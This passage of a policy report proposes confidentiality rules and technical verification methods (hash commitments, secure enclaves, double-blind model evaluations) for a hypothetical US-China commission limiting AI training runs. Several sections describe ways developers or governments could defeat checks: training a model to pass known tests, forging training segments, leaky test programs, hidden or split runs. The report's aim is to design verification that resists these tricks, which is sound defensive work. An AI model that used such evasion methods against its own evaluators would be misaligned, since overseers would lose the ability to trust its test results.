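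Under Article VII of the Convention, member governments must also keep confidential whatever the organisation gives them in confidence, and they may use it only in connection with their rights and obligations under the treaty. An AI agreement needs a similar limit on use, to forbid governments from quietly passing information to the company in Hangzhou.

The OPCW's confidentiality policy (2017) divides secret information into three grades according to the harm a leak could do. Leaking "restricted" information would harm the interests of a government or company, leaking "protected" information could cause substantial damage, and leaking "highly protected" information would cause serious damage. For example, unpublished details of a production process might be protected, while a list of a plant's customers and the quantity each bought might be highly protected. The government that supplies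 the information chooses the grade.

A document's confidentiality grade determines how people handle it, but not who receives it. Every member government is entitled to see the others' declarations, even those marked "highly protected". Inside the organisation, even the most senior official has no automatic right to read a confidential file, and employees see only what their jobs require. The organisation tells a government at least 30 days before it clears an employee to see that country's data.

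The organisation records who opens each confidential file and when. An employee who wants to copy a highly protected document normally needs the recorded consent of a senior colleague, and each copy gets a number. Much of the most sensitive material never reaches The Hague, because inspectors read site plans and process diagrams at the plant and leave them locked up there.

Two of the policy's smaller rules would suit AI data particularly well. If a government reveals something sensitive during an inspection without grading it, inspectors treat it as highly protected until the government tells them otherwise. The policy also allows for new documents being more sensitive than their sources. For example, an analyst's memo that matches coded training runs to satellite images of data centres could identify every developer on the list, even if each entry were fairly harmless on its own.

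The organisation has also changed how it labels unclassified material. In *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, Melono (2024) announced that all such material would carry the label "OPCW OFFICIAL". One advantage is that a missing label becomes a sign that somebody forgot to grade the document.

### A disputes body that companies cannot use

The Confidentiality Commission that Melono was addressing settles disputes about leaks, so it is quite different from a compliance commission. It has 20 members, four from each of five regions, who serve in a personal capacity. If a member government and the organisation disagree over a breach, the commission first tries mediation. If that fails, it can report on the facts and recommend a remedy, but it can impose a decision only if both sides have agreed to arbitration.

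Under the draft procedures in the OPCW's *Report of the First Meeting of the Commission* (1997), only governments or the organisation itself can start a case, so a company cannot. The Commission's members may hear a third party with a substantial interest in the case, which might include the company whose secrets leaked. Hearings are private, and any confidential details go into a classified annex to the final report.

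The members practise on invented cases. Melono told them they were well equipped to do their job "if called upon", which suggests that real disputes have been rare or nonexistent. The organisation may keep secrets well, or governments may not think the procedure is worth using. Either way, the body's record provides little evidence of how it would handle a serious leak.

The OPCW depends on having a neutral organisation to keep its files, which a bilateral AI commission would lack. Each delegation would store the other's data in its own offices, under its own staff. American negotiators could write a limit on use into the treaty, but they would have great difficulty checking whether Chinese officials respected it, particularly since Chinese law requires organisations to help the intelligence services. China would have similar doubts about American agencies. The best way to protect the most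 valuable data is therefore not to give it to the other government.

### How American law protects chemical companies

The OPCW's policy leaves prosecution and compensation to national law. In the United States, that law is the 1998 Act that also requires chemical companies to report. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists the information the Act protects in its *Part 718*. The list covers financial, pricing, personnel and research data, sales and marketing data other than shipments, plant designs, operating methods, chemical structures, and a general category for other trade secrets.

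BIS has also decided in advance which answers on its forms count as confidential business information, so a company does not have to mark them. To protect anything else, a company must identify the information in a cover letter and explain how disclosure would hurt it competitively. An AI statute could copy this almost exactly. The size, dates and model code of a training run would get automatic protection, and a developer would have to justify any further claim. That should discourage developers' lawyers from marking everything confidential.

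The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. Its general exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information, but agencies and courts often argue over what qualifies. The 1998 Act sets a more definite rule for confidential business information collected for the treaty. According to OpenJurist's *22 USC 6744*, officials may not release this information in response to such a request unless the government decides that disclosure is in the national interest. They must normally give the company 30 days' notice of that decision and hold a hearing if the company objects.

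An official who knowingly leaks the information can go to prison for up to five years, compared with one year under the Trade Secrets Act. The penalty also covers OPCW employees but not employees of private companies, presumably because Congress did not expect one chemical company to sit in on questions about another. An AI statute would have to cover company experts, or the engineer who talked on Wednesday would still escape punishment.

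### Two grades of secrets in the Boeing and Airbus disputes

The aircraft disputes at the World Trade Organization (WTO) were closer to the AI problem than the chemical weapons system, which was designed for companies that mostly do not compete with the governments reading their data. The United States accused European governments of subsidising Airbus, the European Union made similar accusations about Boeing, and each side needed price and cost data from the other side's company to argue its case. Only governments can bring WTO cases, so officials argued over confidential information that belonged to two rival companies.

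In July 2012, a panel checking whether the Europeans had obeyed an earlier ruling adopted the confidentiality procedures reproduced in the WTO's *European Communities and Certain Member States*. The procedures created two grades of protected information. *Business confidential information* was non-public information whose release could harm the company it came from. *Highly sensitive business information* was information whose release could cause "exceptional harm", including actual aircraft prices, production costs, business plans and anything gathered during a sales campaign.

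The procedures also listed what a government could not put in the higher grade. For instance, if a government converted an aircraft's average prices into an index starting at 100, the index went in the lower grade because it showed how prices had changed but not what anyone had paid. A developer asked about a sudden rise in its computing could use the same method to show that its use had doubled without revealing the amount.

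Government employees could read the other side's secrets if their government named them on a list. Each side could name up to 30 officials and 20 outside advisers for the higher grade of secrets. Employees of aircraft makers, their suppliers and airlines did not qualify as outside advisers, so nobody on Boeing's staff could read Airbus's prices. However, an outside lawyer who represented Boeing in the case could qualify, and so could a consultant that lawyer hired. An adviser had to be subject to an enforceable professional code that protected confidential information, or work for another adviser who was.

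This compromise gave each government expert help without involving a rival's staff. It depended on a professional code whose violation could end a lawyer's career, and AI engineers have no comparable code. An AI commission would also have fewer independent experts to choose from, because many of the people who understand large training runs work for developers or own shares in them.

Each of the other WTO members that joined the case could name five people to read the lower grade of confidential information, but nobody to read the higher grade. China was one of these members, so its trade officials already have some familiarity with the system.

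Neither side handed its highest-grade files to the other as ordinary documents. The United States kept a copy of its files at its mission in Brussels, where approved Europeans could read them, and the EU kept a copy of its own at its delegation in Washington. Readers used a computer with no network connection, between nine and five on working days. They signed a log and could not bring in recording devices. They could take away handwritten notes, but any printouts were on coloured paper and had to go into a safe or be destroyed at the end of the session.

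Lower-grade information could circulate more freely. Each side could keep one copy at each of several locked sites, including three outside government for its advisers. People had to store the papers in locked containers and send them in double envelopes. When the case ended, everyone had to return or destroy the other side's material, apart from an archive copy at the WTO. The hard drives of the isolated computers also had to be destroyed.

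The panel could not disclose information of either grade in its report, but it could state conclusions drawn from it. A reader might learn that Airbus had undercut Boeing without seeing either price. Governments that put secrets in their written arguments also had to supply a version that left them out but was complete enough to follow. The WTO's published appeal rulings marked each deletion with asterisks in brackets, so readers could see where something was missing.

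### Where the aircraft procedures ran into trouble

The system was slow. In May 2013, American exhibits containing highly sensitive information reached the reading room in Brussels late, partly because of an American public holiday. The Europeans lost four days as a result and waited 11 days for another exhibit. The panel gave them two more weeks to respond. A two-week delay is minor in a dispute that lasts for years, but it could be serious if a government suspects that a forbidden training run is still going on.

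Some of the rules were also vague. That same month, the Americans sent protected answers by ordinary email, although the procedures allowed only "secure" email. The panel found that nobody had defined "secure" and asked both sides for suggestions. It took no further action after the Americans reminded their staff of the rules.

The most serious complaint concerned Chetan Sanghvi, a consultant to the American side. The United States named him an approved reader on 15 May, and he finished a report citing protected European exhibits on 21 May. The EU doubted that he could have written it in six days and pointed out that he had not visited the Washington reading room since his approval. The United States replied that he had done much of the work beforehand from unprotected documents and had seen nothing secret before 15 May. The panel accepted this explanation on 12 June.

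It relied largely on the Americans' word, since the procedures required a log for the reading rooms but not for the lower-grade papers that each side kept in its own offices. An AI commission should log access to papers of every grade, but it should probably seal the logs and open them only after a suspected leak. Otherwise the owner of a file could see which pages the other side's analysts had studied and work out what they suspected.

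Despite these problems, the panel in a later WTO case about tax incentives for Boeing adopted the same two grades in January 2016 (WTO, *United States*).

### Grades for an AI commission

The following table adapts the two systems to an agreement that limits individual training runs. All the grades and numbers are illustrative.

| Grade | Examples | Who may read it | Where | Copies and disposal |
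|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Coded run records; national chip totals | 50 named officials on each side | Government offices | Numbered copies, destroyed after five years |
| Protected | Addresses of large sites; the developer behind a code | 15 named officials on each side | A locked room at each delegation's offices | One copy, destroyed a year after the matter closes |
| Highly protected | Extracts from run logs; detailed test results | Five named officials and two outside advisers on each side | The owner's embassy, on a computer with no network | No copies; notes stay in the embassy's safe |

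The table omits model weights and training code because they should never enter the commission's files. It also omits company employees, because a company could learn a good deal about its rivals even from a national total by subtracting its own share. An employee who needs to see a particular item should get specific permission for that item.

Under the WTO rules, the duty to return or destroy papers began when the case ended. A standing commission has no end date, so each file needs one. The size of a training run will probably be of little commercial interest after a few years, but a clever training method could stay valuable for much longer. The OPCW assumes a confidentiality grade lasts indefinitely unless the government that supplied the information sets a limit, which is safe but leaves a growing archive to protect.

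Both governments also need a way to challenge a grade. In the aircraft disputes, the panel decided whether a government had graded a document too highly, and the government could then lower the grade or withdraw the document. A bilateral commission has no judge, so the agreement should assign a grade to each routine item in advance. It should also adopt the OPCW's rule that a government may not use secrecy to hide a violation.

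For emergencies, the two sides could agree on a faster procedure. An official might show the other delegation a highly protected page over a secure video link and record who watched. This is less secure than an embassy reading room, so both commissioners should have to approve it.

### What a developer would have to keep secret

A developer could accept secrecy duties by contract as a condition of taking part, which would work for a company that advises a delegation voluntarily. A statute is better for binding limits because it also covers companies that refuse to sign, and a prosecutor can enforce it against former employees. The undertakings that individual experts sign would add to the company's duties.

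The company's first duty would be not to disclose which questions the other delegation asked, what the company's own government answered, or whether the company was involved at all. It should still be free to talk about its own work, just as the WTO procedures generally left each side free to handle its own secrets as it liked. For example, a developer could publish the size of its latest training run, but should not disclose that the Chinese delegation had asked about it.

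Information about the other side's companies needs a stricter rule. A developer should receive it only when its government needs help understanding it, and should use it only to give that help. But an engineer who learns how a Chinese company cut its training costs will find it hard to forget, and may later have a similar idea independently. To guard against false accusations, the national authority should record exactly what it showed the engineer, and the developer should keep dated records of its own research.

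Inside the company, the safest arrangement is a small compliance team with its own locked storage, separate from the people who plan training runs or set prices. Directors and lawyers who need to know about a serious question can usually work from a summary. The rule should also forbid staff from using commission documents as training data or pasting them into the company's AI assistants. Employees of an AI developer are particularly likely to paste documents into an assistant out of habit, and the text could then remain in logs that hundreds of people can search.

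A developer would also have to report breaches to the national authority, perhaps within 24 hours, so that officials could warn the other government before it learned of the leak from the press. The duty should also cover lapses that could have led to a leak but didn't. The OPCW treats a failure to follow the handling rules as a violation if it creates a clear risk of disclosure, even if no secret gets out. An engineer who left a protected file on a shared drive for a week would have to report the lapse even if nobody had opened the file.

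### Securities law and listed developers

These confidentiality duties will sometimes conflict with laws that require a company to disclose information. For example, Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), so it now has duties to investors as well as to governments.

American securities law does not require companies to announce every important fact as soon as they learn of it. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the main anti-fraud rule, although a half-truth can. Under the law on share offerings, however, a company can be liable for leaving a required fact out of its registration statement.

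Suppose the Chinese delegation asks about a listed developer's training run. The developer usually would not have to announce the question. But if it warned in its next quarterly report that a foreign government "could" one day question its training, investors might later complain that it had presented something that had already happened as a mere possibility. And if the developer had to withdraw a model that earned a fifth of its revenue, it would almost certainly have to tell investors. A sensible confidentiality rule would let the developer report the effect on its business without saying which delegation asked the question or what anyone said in the meeting.

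Officials could gain more control by classifying the exchange as a national security secret. A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule keeps classified information out of company filings, and the responsible agency supplies a statement explaining the omission. Marking information "restricted" under the agreement would not have this effect by itself. The government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so it could classify its own minutes of a meeting but normally not the developer's original logs.

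A stolen model presents a more urgent conflict. SEC rules adopted in 2023 gave companies four business days to disclose a cyberattack after deciding it was important to investors. The Attorney General could delay disclosure, initially for up to 30 days, if disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety. The national authority should know whom to call at the Justice Department, because four days is very little time to consult another government as well.

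Employees and officials who know about a pending question must not trade the company's shares or tip off others who might. The agreement should include this rule explicitly, because American prosecutors may be unable in practice to pursue a foreign delegate. A Chinese developer listed in Hong Kong would have a further problem, because companies listed there must generally disclose price-sensitive information as soon as they reasonably can. Hong Kong law makes some exceptions for information that a company keeps confidential, and the developer's lawyers would need to check that one of them applied.

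### Courts, Congress and whistleblowers

A private secrecy agreement does not excuse a company from obeying a subpoena. Under the 1998 Act, officials must provide confidential chemical data when it is relevant to a legal proceeding, but protect it as far as practicable. A judge can let only the lawyers see the data, close part of a hearing or examine a document privately. The confidentiality rule should require a developer that receives a subpoena to notify the national authority promptly, so that the authority can ask the court for these protections. If national security is at stake, the government can also claim the state secrets privilege, which the company cannot claim.

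The 1998 Act also requires officials to share the data with other federal agencies for use in enforcing any law. An AI statute with the same provision would give the Federal Trade Commission and prosecutors access to developers' reports, so Congress should include it only if it has decided to let them use the reports for enforcement.

Congress also gave itself access to the chemical data. The chair and the most senior minority-party member of a committee with jurisdiction can each obtain it by written request. Members and their staff may not disclose it unless the law authorises them to. The Constitution limits enforcement of this rule. In 1971, Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting, and the Supreme Court held the next year that he could not be prosecuted for it. A foreign government that hands over its companies'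 data has to accept this risk, though showing members the files in a reading room would reduce it.

A confidentiality rule must also allow whistleblowing, since an employee may be the only person able to reveal that a declaration is false. SEC rules already forbid companies from using secrecy agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency's staff. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks when they report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives a person immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to an American official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law.

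That immunity does not cover disclosures to a foreign government. An American engineer who believed that a developer had hidden a run could safely approach the right American officials, but would take a serious legal risk by going to the Chinese delegation. China might fear that Washington would suppress the complaint. The agreement could partly address this concern by requiring each government to correct any declaration it learns is false, whatever the source, though this would still depend on the honesty of the government that received the complaint.

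### Exceptions the rule needs

An illustrative clause could allow a developer or its employees to disclose protected information in these cases:

1. The information is the company's own, and disclosing it does not reveal a question in the commission or another company's data.
2. The information was already public, or the company can show that it learned it independently.
3. Both the government that supplied the information and the company it describes have agreed.
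4. A director, lawyer or auditor needs it to do their job and has accepted the same duty of secrecy.
5. Securities law requires the disclosure, and the company limits it to what investors need.
6. A court or agency has lawfully ordered it, and the company has told the national authority first, unless the law forbids that.
7. A congressional committee with jurisdiction has formally requested it.
8. An employee is reporting a suspected violation to an official or lawyer whom the law allows the employee to approach.
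9. Someone needs an immediate warning to prevent serious harm, such as the victim of an attack by a company's AI agents.

The eighth exception should not require the employee to notify the company or the national authority beforehand, because either might be the subject of the complaint. Under the other exceptions, the company should disclose as little as it can and keep a record of what it discloses.

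The two governments should exchange lists of these exceptions before they exchange any data. If China knows that an American court can order a developer to produce a file, it can decide what to put in the file, and it will have less reason to treat such an order as a breach of the agreement. China should describe its own exceptions just as precisely, including when its security services may read American data. If it will not, American officials should assume that the security services can read the data, and limit what they send.

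## Checking compliance without revealing trade secrets

Limiting what each government sends protects developers, but a Chinese delegate who receives almost nothing cannot check an American declaration. Computer scientists have developed methods that ease this problem by letting one side test a claim about secret data without seeing the data. Companies and government institutes have tried some of them on AI models. The trials described below examined finished models, which is easier than checking the size of a training run.

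### Who could profit from a leak

A developer's secrets could benefit developers in the other country, rivals at home, and thieves such as criminals, spies from a third country or dishonest employees. The table gives an illustrative ranking of five secrets, from least to most valuable overall.

| Secret | Developers in the other country | Rivals at home | Outside thieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster size | Can judge how many chips they need to keep up | Can bid for the same chips, land and power | Learn which sites are worth attacking |
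| Release date | Can prepare to copy the model's answers from the first day | Can launch first or cut prices | Can trade the developer's shares |
| Full safety test results | Learn where the model is weak | Can mention the failures to customers | Learn which safeguards are easiest to get round |
| Training methods | Can train a better model on the same chips | Can do the same, and the copying is hard to prove | Can sell them to another developer |
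| Model weights | Can run the model and train it further | Can study them, but would risk a lawsuit by selling the model | Can run the model without its safeguards or demand a ransom |

The order depends on the recipient. An American rival would probably prefer training methods to weights, because a court could stop it from selling a stolen model, but an engineer can remember a good training method and use it at a new job. A release date is valuable to rivals only in the few months before the launch.

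A limit on training runs concerns only the size of each run, but the best way to check a doubtful figure is to repeat part of the run, which requires the training code and intermediate copies of the weights. Most of the methods below are meant to let a computer use that material without the other delegation seeing it.

### The 2026 accusations of model copying

Any such scheme has to work between governments that already accuse each other of bad faith. The fullest American statement of the charge against Chinese developers is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published in September 2026. Distillation requires only a model's answers to a great many questions, so a company can do it without the original model's weights.

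The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since late 2024. According to the advisory, the companies avoided geographic restrictions by buying access through a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations". Moonshot, for example, allegedly used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate technique but objected to its scale, the copying of restricted capabilities and the breach of American companies' terms of use.

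The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. This may be only a drafting error, though a Chinese delegate would certainly bring it up.

China's commerce ministry replied on 9 September that the accusations had no legal basis. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that a spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said some American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. The ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, but also said it was willing to hold constructive talks. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and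 smears* (Stan, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry also rejected the advisory.

The dispute shows why a commission should treat a model's answers as valuable in themselves. If Chinese officials tested an American model and took home the full text of its answers, they would have material for distillation. A thousand answers of 500 tokens each would come to only half a million tokens, thousands of times fewer than the agencies described. But if the model were unreleased, the officials could not buy those answers from a reseller.

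### Committing to a record with a hash

A *cryptographic hash* is a short string that a computer calculates from a file. With SHA-256, a common method, the string is 64 characters long whatever the file's size. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single character of the file produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

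A developer could use a hash to fix the contents of a record without revealing them:

1. The developer writes the record of a training run, including its size, dates and logs.
2. It adds a long random number, which it keeps secret along with the record.
3. It calculates the hash of the record and the random number together. The national authority gives this hash to the other delegation, which notes the date.
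4. If the other delegation later questions the run, the developer supplies the record and the random number to a checker that both sides accept. The checker recalculates the hash and compares it with the one from step 3.

The random number prevents the other delegation from guessing the run's size. If the developer hashed only the size, to two significant figures, there would be just 270 possible values between 10²⁵ and 10²⁸. The other delegation could hash them all in well under a second and see which one matched.

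A developer can also commit to a long record and later open only parts of it. Suppose it divides a training run into 10,000 segments and saves a copy of the weights at the start and end of each. It hashes every segment, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains. To show that one segment belongs to the original record, it needs to reveal only that segment and about 14 hashes. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses a tree of hashes like this, with random numbers added at the bottom so that the hashes reveal nothing about the unopened segments.

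In *OVIG* (2026), a design for auditing training, the company commits to its records before the system randomly chooses which segments to check, so it cannot prepare only the parts that the auditors will see. If 5 per cent of 10,000 segments were false and the checker repeated 60 of them, it would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false segment.

The checker would restart the training from the first saved copy of the weights and check whether the result roughly matched the second. Large training runs rarely repeat exactly, so the two sides would have to agree on how close the match must be. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to fake segments that pass this test, so the checker would need further tests for signs of forgery.

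A hash by itself shows only that the record has not changed. If a developer hashes a false log in June, the log will still match its hash in December. *OVIG* also does not keep the data private in a dispute, because somebody has to see the segments to repeat them, and they contain some of the developer's most valuable secrets.

### Running an agreed program inside protected hardware

To keep those segments secret, the two sides could process them in a *secure enclave*, a protected area of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot look into. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with an old puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which is richer without disclosing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that takes two numbers, reports which is larger, deletes both and shuts down. One of them starts the program in an enclave, both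 confirm it is the right program, and each sends in a balance.

The confirmation depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip uses them to derive a key for signing messages, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate that lets anyone check the signature. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes each layer of its software and signs the results. Each user supplies a new random number for the chip to include in its signed report, so nobody can pass off an old one as current.

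The users then compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed to run. If the hashes match, the users send their data through an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave. The chip encrypts its working memory with a temporary key and destroys the key when the enclave stops.

For a training run with a limit of 10²⁷ operations, the agreed program could check the developer's segments against the original hash, rerun a sample of them, add up the operations and compare the total with the limit. It would release only "yes" or "no". If the delegates needed more detail, it could release a size range, such as "between 5 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷".

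A yes-or-no answer limits how much anyone could steal because it carries at most one bit of information. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, take up 16 trillion bits. Baker and colleagues suggest that a developer could therefore accept a test without seeing the questions, as long as it could see how little information came out. The program could also let the test use the model without reading individual weights.

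The other delegation may have good reasons for hiding its questions. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) points out that a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and that a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass them. The developer fears that a secret test might do something other than what the officials claim. A reasonable compromise is to keep the questions secret but let the developer inspect the test program and cap the length of the answer.

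An enclave still requires some trust. Trask, Messing and colleagues describe it as safe unless the company that runs the computer and the company that made the chip conspire against the user. A British institute testing an American model can comfortably assume they won't. But a Chinese delegation would be relying on chips from Nvidia, Intel or AMD, all of which Washington could pressure. American officials would have the same doubts about Huawei chips.

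### The OpenMined demonstration

In 2024, the nonprofit OpenMined tested an enclave with the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the trial, which was deliberately small, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old OpenAI model that anyone can download, as a stand-in for its own models. The Institute supplied five rows from a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio as a stand-in for its confidential questions.

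Each organisation put its real material on its own server, along with a fake version in the same format. A researcher could write the test code using only the fakes. Staff at both organisations then read and approved the code and the rules about who would receive the result. The servers sent the real model and data in encrypted form to an enclave with an Nvidia H100 chip on Microsoft's cloud. The enclave ran GPT-2 on the five rows, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

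With everyone on a call, agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The transfer, the computation and the return of the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent most of the time deciding what they were willing to approve, which would presumably take two governments that distrust each other much longer.

The procedure hid the weights from the Institute and the dataset from Anthropic, but it did not hide the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which developers usually want to keep secret. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues also warned that in a larger cluster, the timing of messages between chips could reveal information about the model. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 trial did not reach the main goal, because neither side had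 put real secrets at risk.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announces a second such trial, carried out in 2026, in which outside testers examined Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights, and Google could not see the test prompts. One tester, the nonprofit research institute AVERI, used prompts that no model had processed before, on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own prompts.

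Google also had secrets in the code that runs the model. Trask, Messing and colleagues propose letting a company black out parts of its code if software can confirm that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. But Gemini's code relied on some of Google's own functions, and replacing them would have taken too much work, so AVERI agreed to go ahead without being able to inspect all the code. Google's services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. AVERI could decide to trust Google on these points, but a Chinese ministry would be unwise to do so.

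In the Gemini trial, AVERI decrypted the model's answers and its staff graded them, so the testers saw the full text. This would also be unsuitable for a compliance commission, because the answers could be used to distill the model. A program inside the enclave would have to grade the answers instead and release only the score.

Both trials also lacked a check on where the model came from. An enclave can show that a particular model passed a test, but officials also need to know that it is the model from the declared training run. The enclave could hash the weights and sign the result, as in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, and officials could compare this hash with the one the developer committed to when training ended.

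Checking that customers are using the same model is harder. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google sells protected computing but does not offer it for ordinary requests to Gemini through its cloud service, and that Anthropic and OpenAI do not document any equivalent.

### What is ready and what needs new hardware

Developers could start hashing their training logs now, at very little cost. A commission should probably ask them to do so from its first day, even if the two governments have not yet agreed on how to check the logs. If a developer starts hashing only after somebody questions a run, it cannot prove that it had not altered the log before then.

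Harack thinks enclaves are probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, because their designers did not build them to resist the great powers. A leading developer's unreleased weights are hard to place in either category, since they are commercial property that a foreign intelligence service would very much like to have. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that existing AI chips could withstand a determined government.

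Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in the security features of Intel and AMD chips. Software updates can fix some flaws, but not those in a chip's physical design, which may require replacing the chip. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

The amount of computing required is a further obstacle. The Gemini trial used one H100. Repeating 60 of the 10,000 segments in the earlier example would take only 0.6 per cent of the original computing. For a run of 6 × 10²⁶ operations, however, that would occupy a single H100 for nearly 300 years, or 10,000 of them for about ten days. Shorter segments would reduce the work, but the developer would have to save more copies of the weights.

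Harack and colleagues describe an alternative that does not depend on the security of the AI chips. Devices on the network would hash all data passing between computers in a data centre. The developer would later supply the original data to a neutral data centre, which the two governments would build and guard together. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the hashes, then run the agreed checks. It would be much harder for the developer to commit to a false log, because the devices would hash the actual traffic.

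The devices could be fairly simple. An older chip factory could make them while both governments watched, whereas nobody can fully inspect a finished advanced chip without destroying it. In 2025, Harack and colleagues thought designing, building and installing the devices might take as little as several months of focused work. They were more cautious about the whole system, judging that rules on data-centre computing could not yet be verified but could be after five years of serious effort.

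Later work has filled in some of the design. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" to capture and process a cluster's traffic, but the design is still only an outline. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that controls of this general kind are feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice". Baker and colleagues point out that tapping every connection between AI chips would require changes to proprietary equipment. Taps placed further away would be easier to install but would miss some of the traffic. If the traffic were encrypted, the developer would have to share the key.

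Baker and colleagues also explain how two governments that distrust each other could share a secure computer room. The side doing the checking would supply and guard the computers so that nobody could rig the results. The side with the secrets would control the space around them, block radio signals and make sure nobody left with a storage device. This arrangement needs guards and walls more than new technology, but it would still need enough computers for the job.

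Physical access can replace technology that is not ready. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately, while chips that securely report their own location would need better protection against tampering. They also suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but a slower link to the outside, fast enough to send text to customers but too slow for efficient large-scale training. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code.

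### What repeated questions reveal

A series of yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot, even if each one reveals very little. Suppose the other delegation may ask whether a run exceeded any size it chooses, and that the run's size, to two significant figures, could be any of 270 values. If the delegation starts in the middle and halves the remaining range with each answer, it needs at most nine questions to find the size the developer wanted to hide.

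The simplest remedy is to specify the question in the agreement. If the program can only compare a run with the legal limit, asking again produces the same answer. A size range should have fixed boundaries for the same reason.

Adding a random error to each answer is less reliable. If the errors are independent and typically about 10 per cent, the average of 100 answers to the same question will typically be within about 1 per cent of the true figure. The program could prevent this by storing its first answer and repeating it, but a random error could still make a lawful run appear to exceed the legal limit.

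A test could also be designed to leak data through its answers. For example, it could report "pass" if a certain digit in the training code was 0 and "fail" if it was 1. A thousand such tests would reveal a thousand digits, enough for a short but valuable formula. Restricting what the test can read makes this much harder. The time a test takes to run can also reveal information, so it should return its answer at a fixed time after it starts rather than as soon as it finishes.

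These precautions are easiest to apply to routine checks. In a dispute, officials will want to ask follow-up questions that aren't in the agreement, and Baker and colleagues recognise that tests run interactively by people are harder to keep confidential. The two governments could cap the total information released about each run. For example, they might allow one answer about the limit, one size range and three further yes-or-no questions that both sides had approved. The developer should keep its own count, because questions that look harmless separately may together reveal a secret.

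### Computation that nobody declared

Hashes and enclaves can check only the computation that someone submits. If a developer declares a run and every check confirms that it stayed within the limit, the other delegation still does not know whether the developer also carried out an undeclared run.

A developer could hide a run in a data centre known to the other government or in an undeclared one. In a known data centre, network devices could detect undeclared work, and officials could add up the chip-hours to see whether enough were unaccounted for to allow a violation. Neither method works in an undeclared data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) therefore treats an agreement's threshold as applying to all computing capacity, so every cluster large enough to break the rules needs checking.

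A government that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to be detected. If inspectors have a 99 per cent chance of catching a false declaration but only a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden cluster, the government will build the cluster. Raising the first figure to 99.9 per cent would not increase its chance of being caught. This is a reason not to spend too much of a commission's budget on elaborate proofs about declared runs.

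A government could also split a forbidden run, doing half in the unexplained hours of a known data centre and half in a hidden one. Each half might be too small to set off an alarm. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check at half the level that counts as a violation.

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret buildings, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many small sites. Few companies make advanced chips, so there are fewer places to watch. Chips that left the factory before the agreement would be harder to trace.

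Employees may notice violations that monitoring equipment misses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini models, not including many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. A secret training run of that size would need many people to keep quiet, and some might report it if the agreement gave them a safe way to do so. But Baker and colleagues expect that AI could take over much of the engineering work, so fewer people would know about a hidden run.

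## Clearing and seating company experts

A secure enclave can confirm that a training run stayed under a limit, but it cannot show why a developer paid for 240 million chip-hours and used only 12 per cent of their capacity. An engineer who worked on the run could probably explain it in a few minutes. The American delegation would have to decide whether that engineer may attend the meeting, read its papers, or speak for the United States.

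### Four roles for an expert

The engineer could join the government temporarily, sit with the delegation as a private adviser, appear as a witness for one item, or advise officials from outside the room. The table is illustrative and assumes that an AI commission adapted existing American practice.

| Role | Authority to speak | Access to papers | Conflict-of-interest rules | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
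| Temporary government employee | Can speak for the United States, on instructions | Whatever the job requires, with a clearance | Criminal law forbids work that affects the employee's finances or outside employer, unless officials waive it | The best-qualified people often own a developer's shares |
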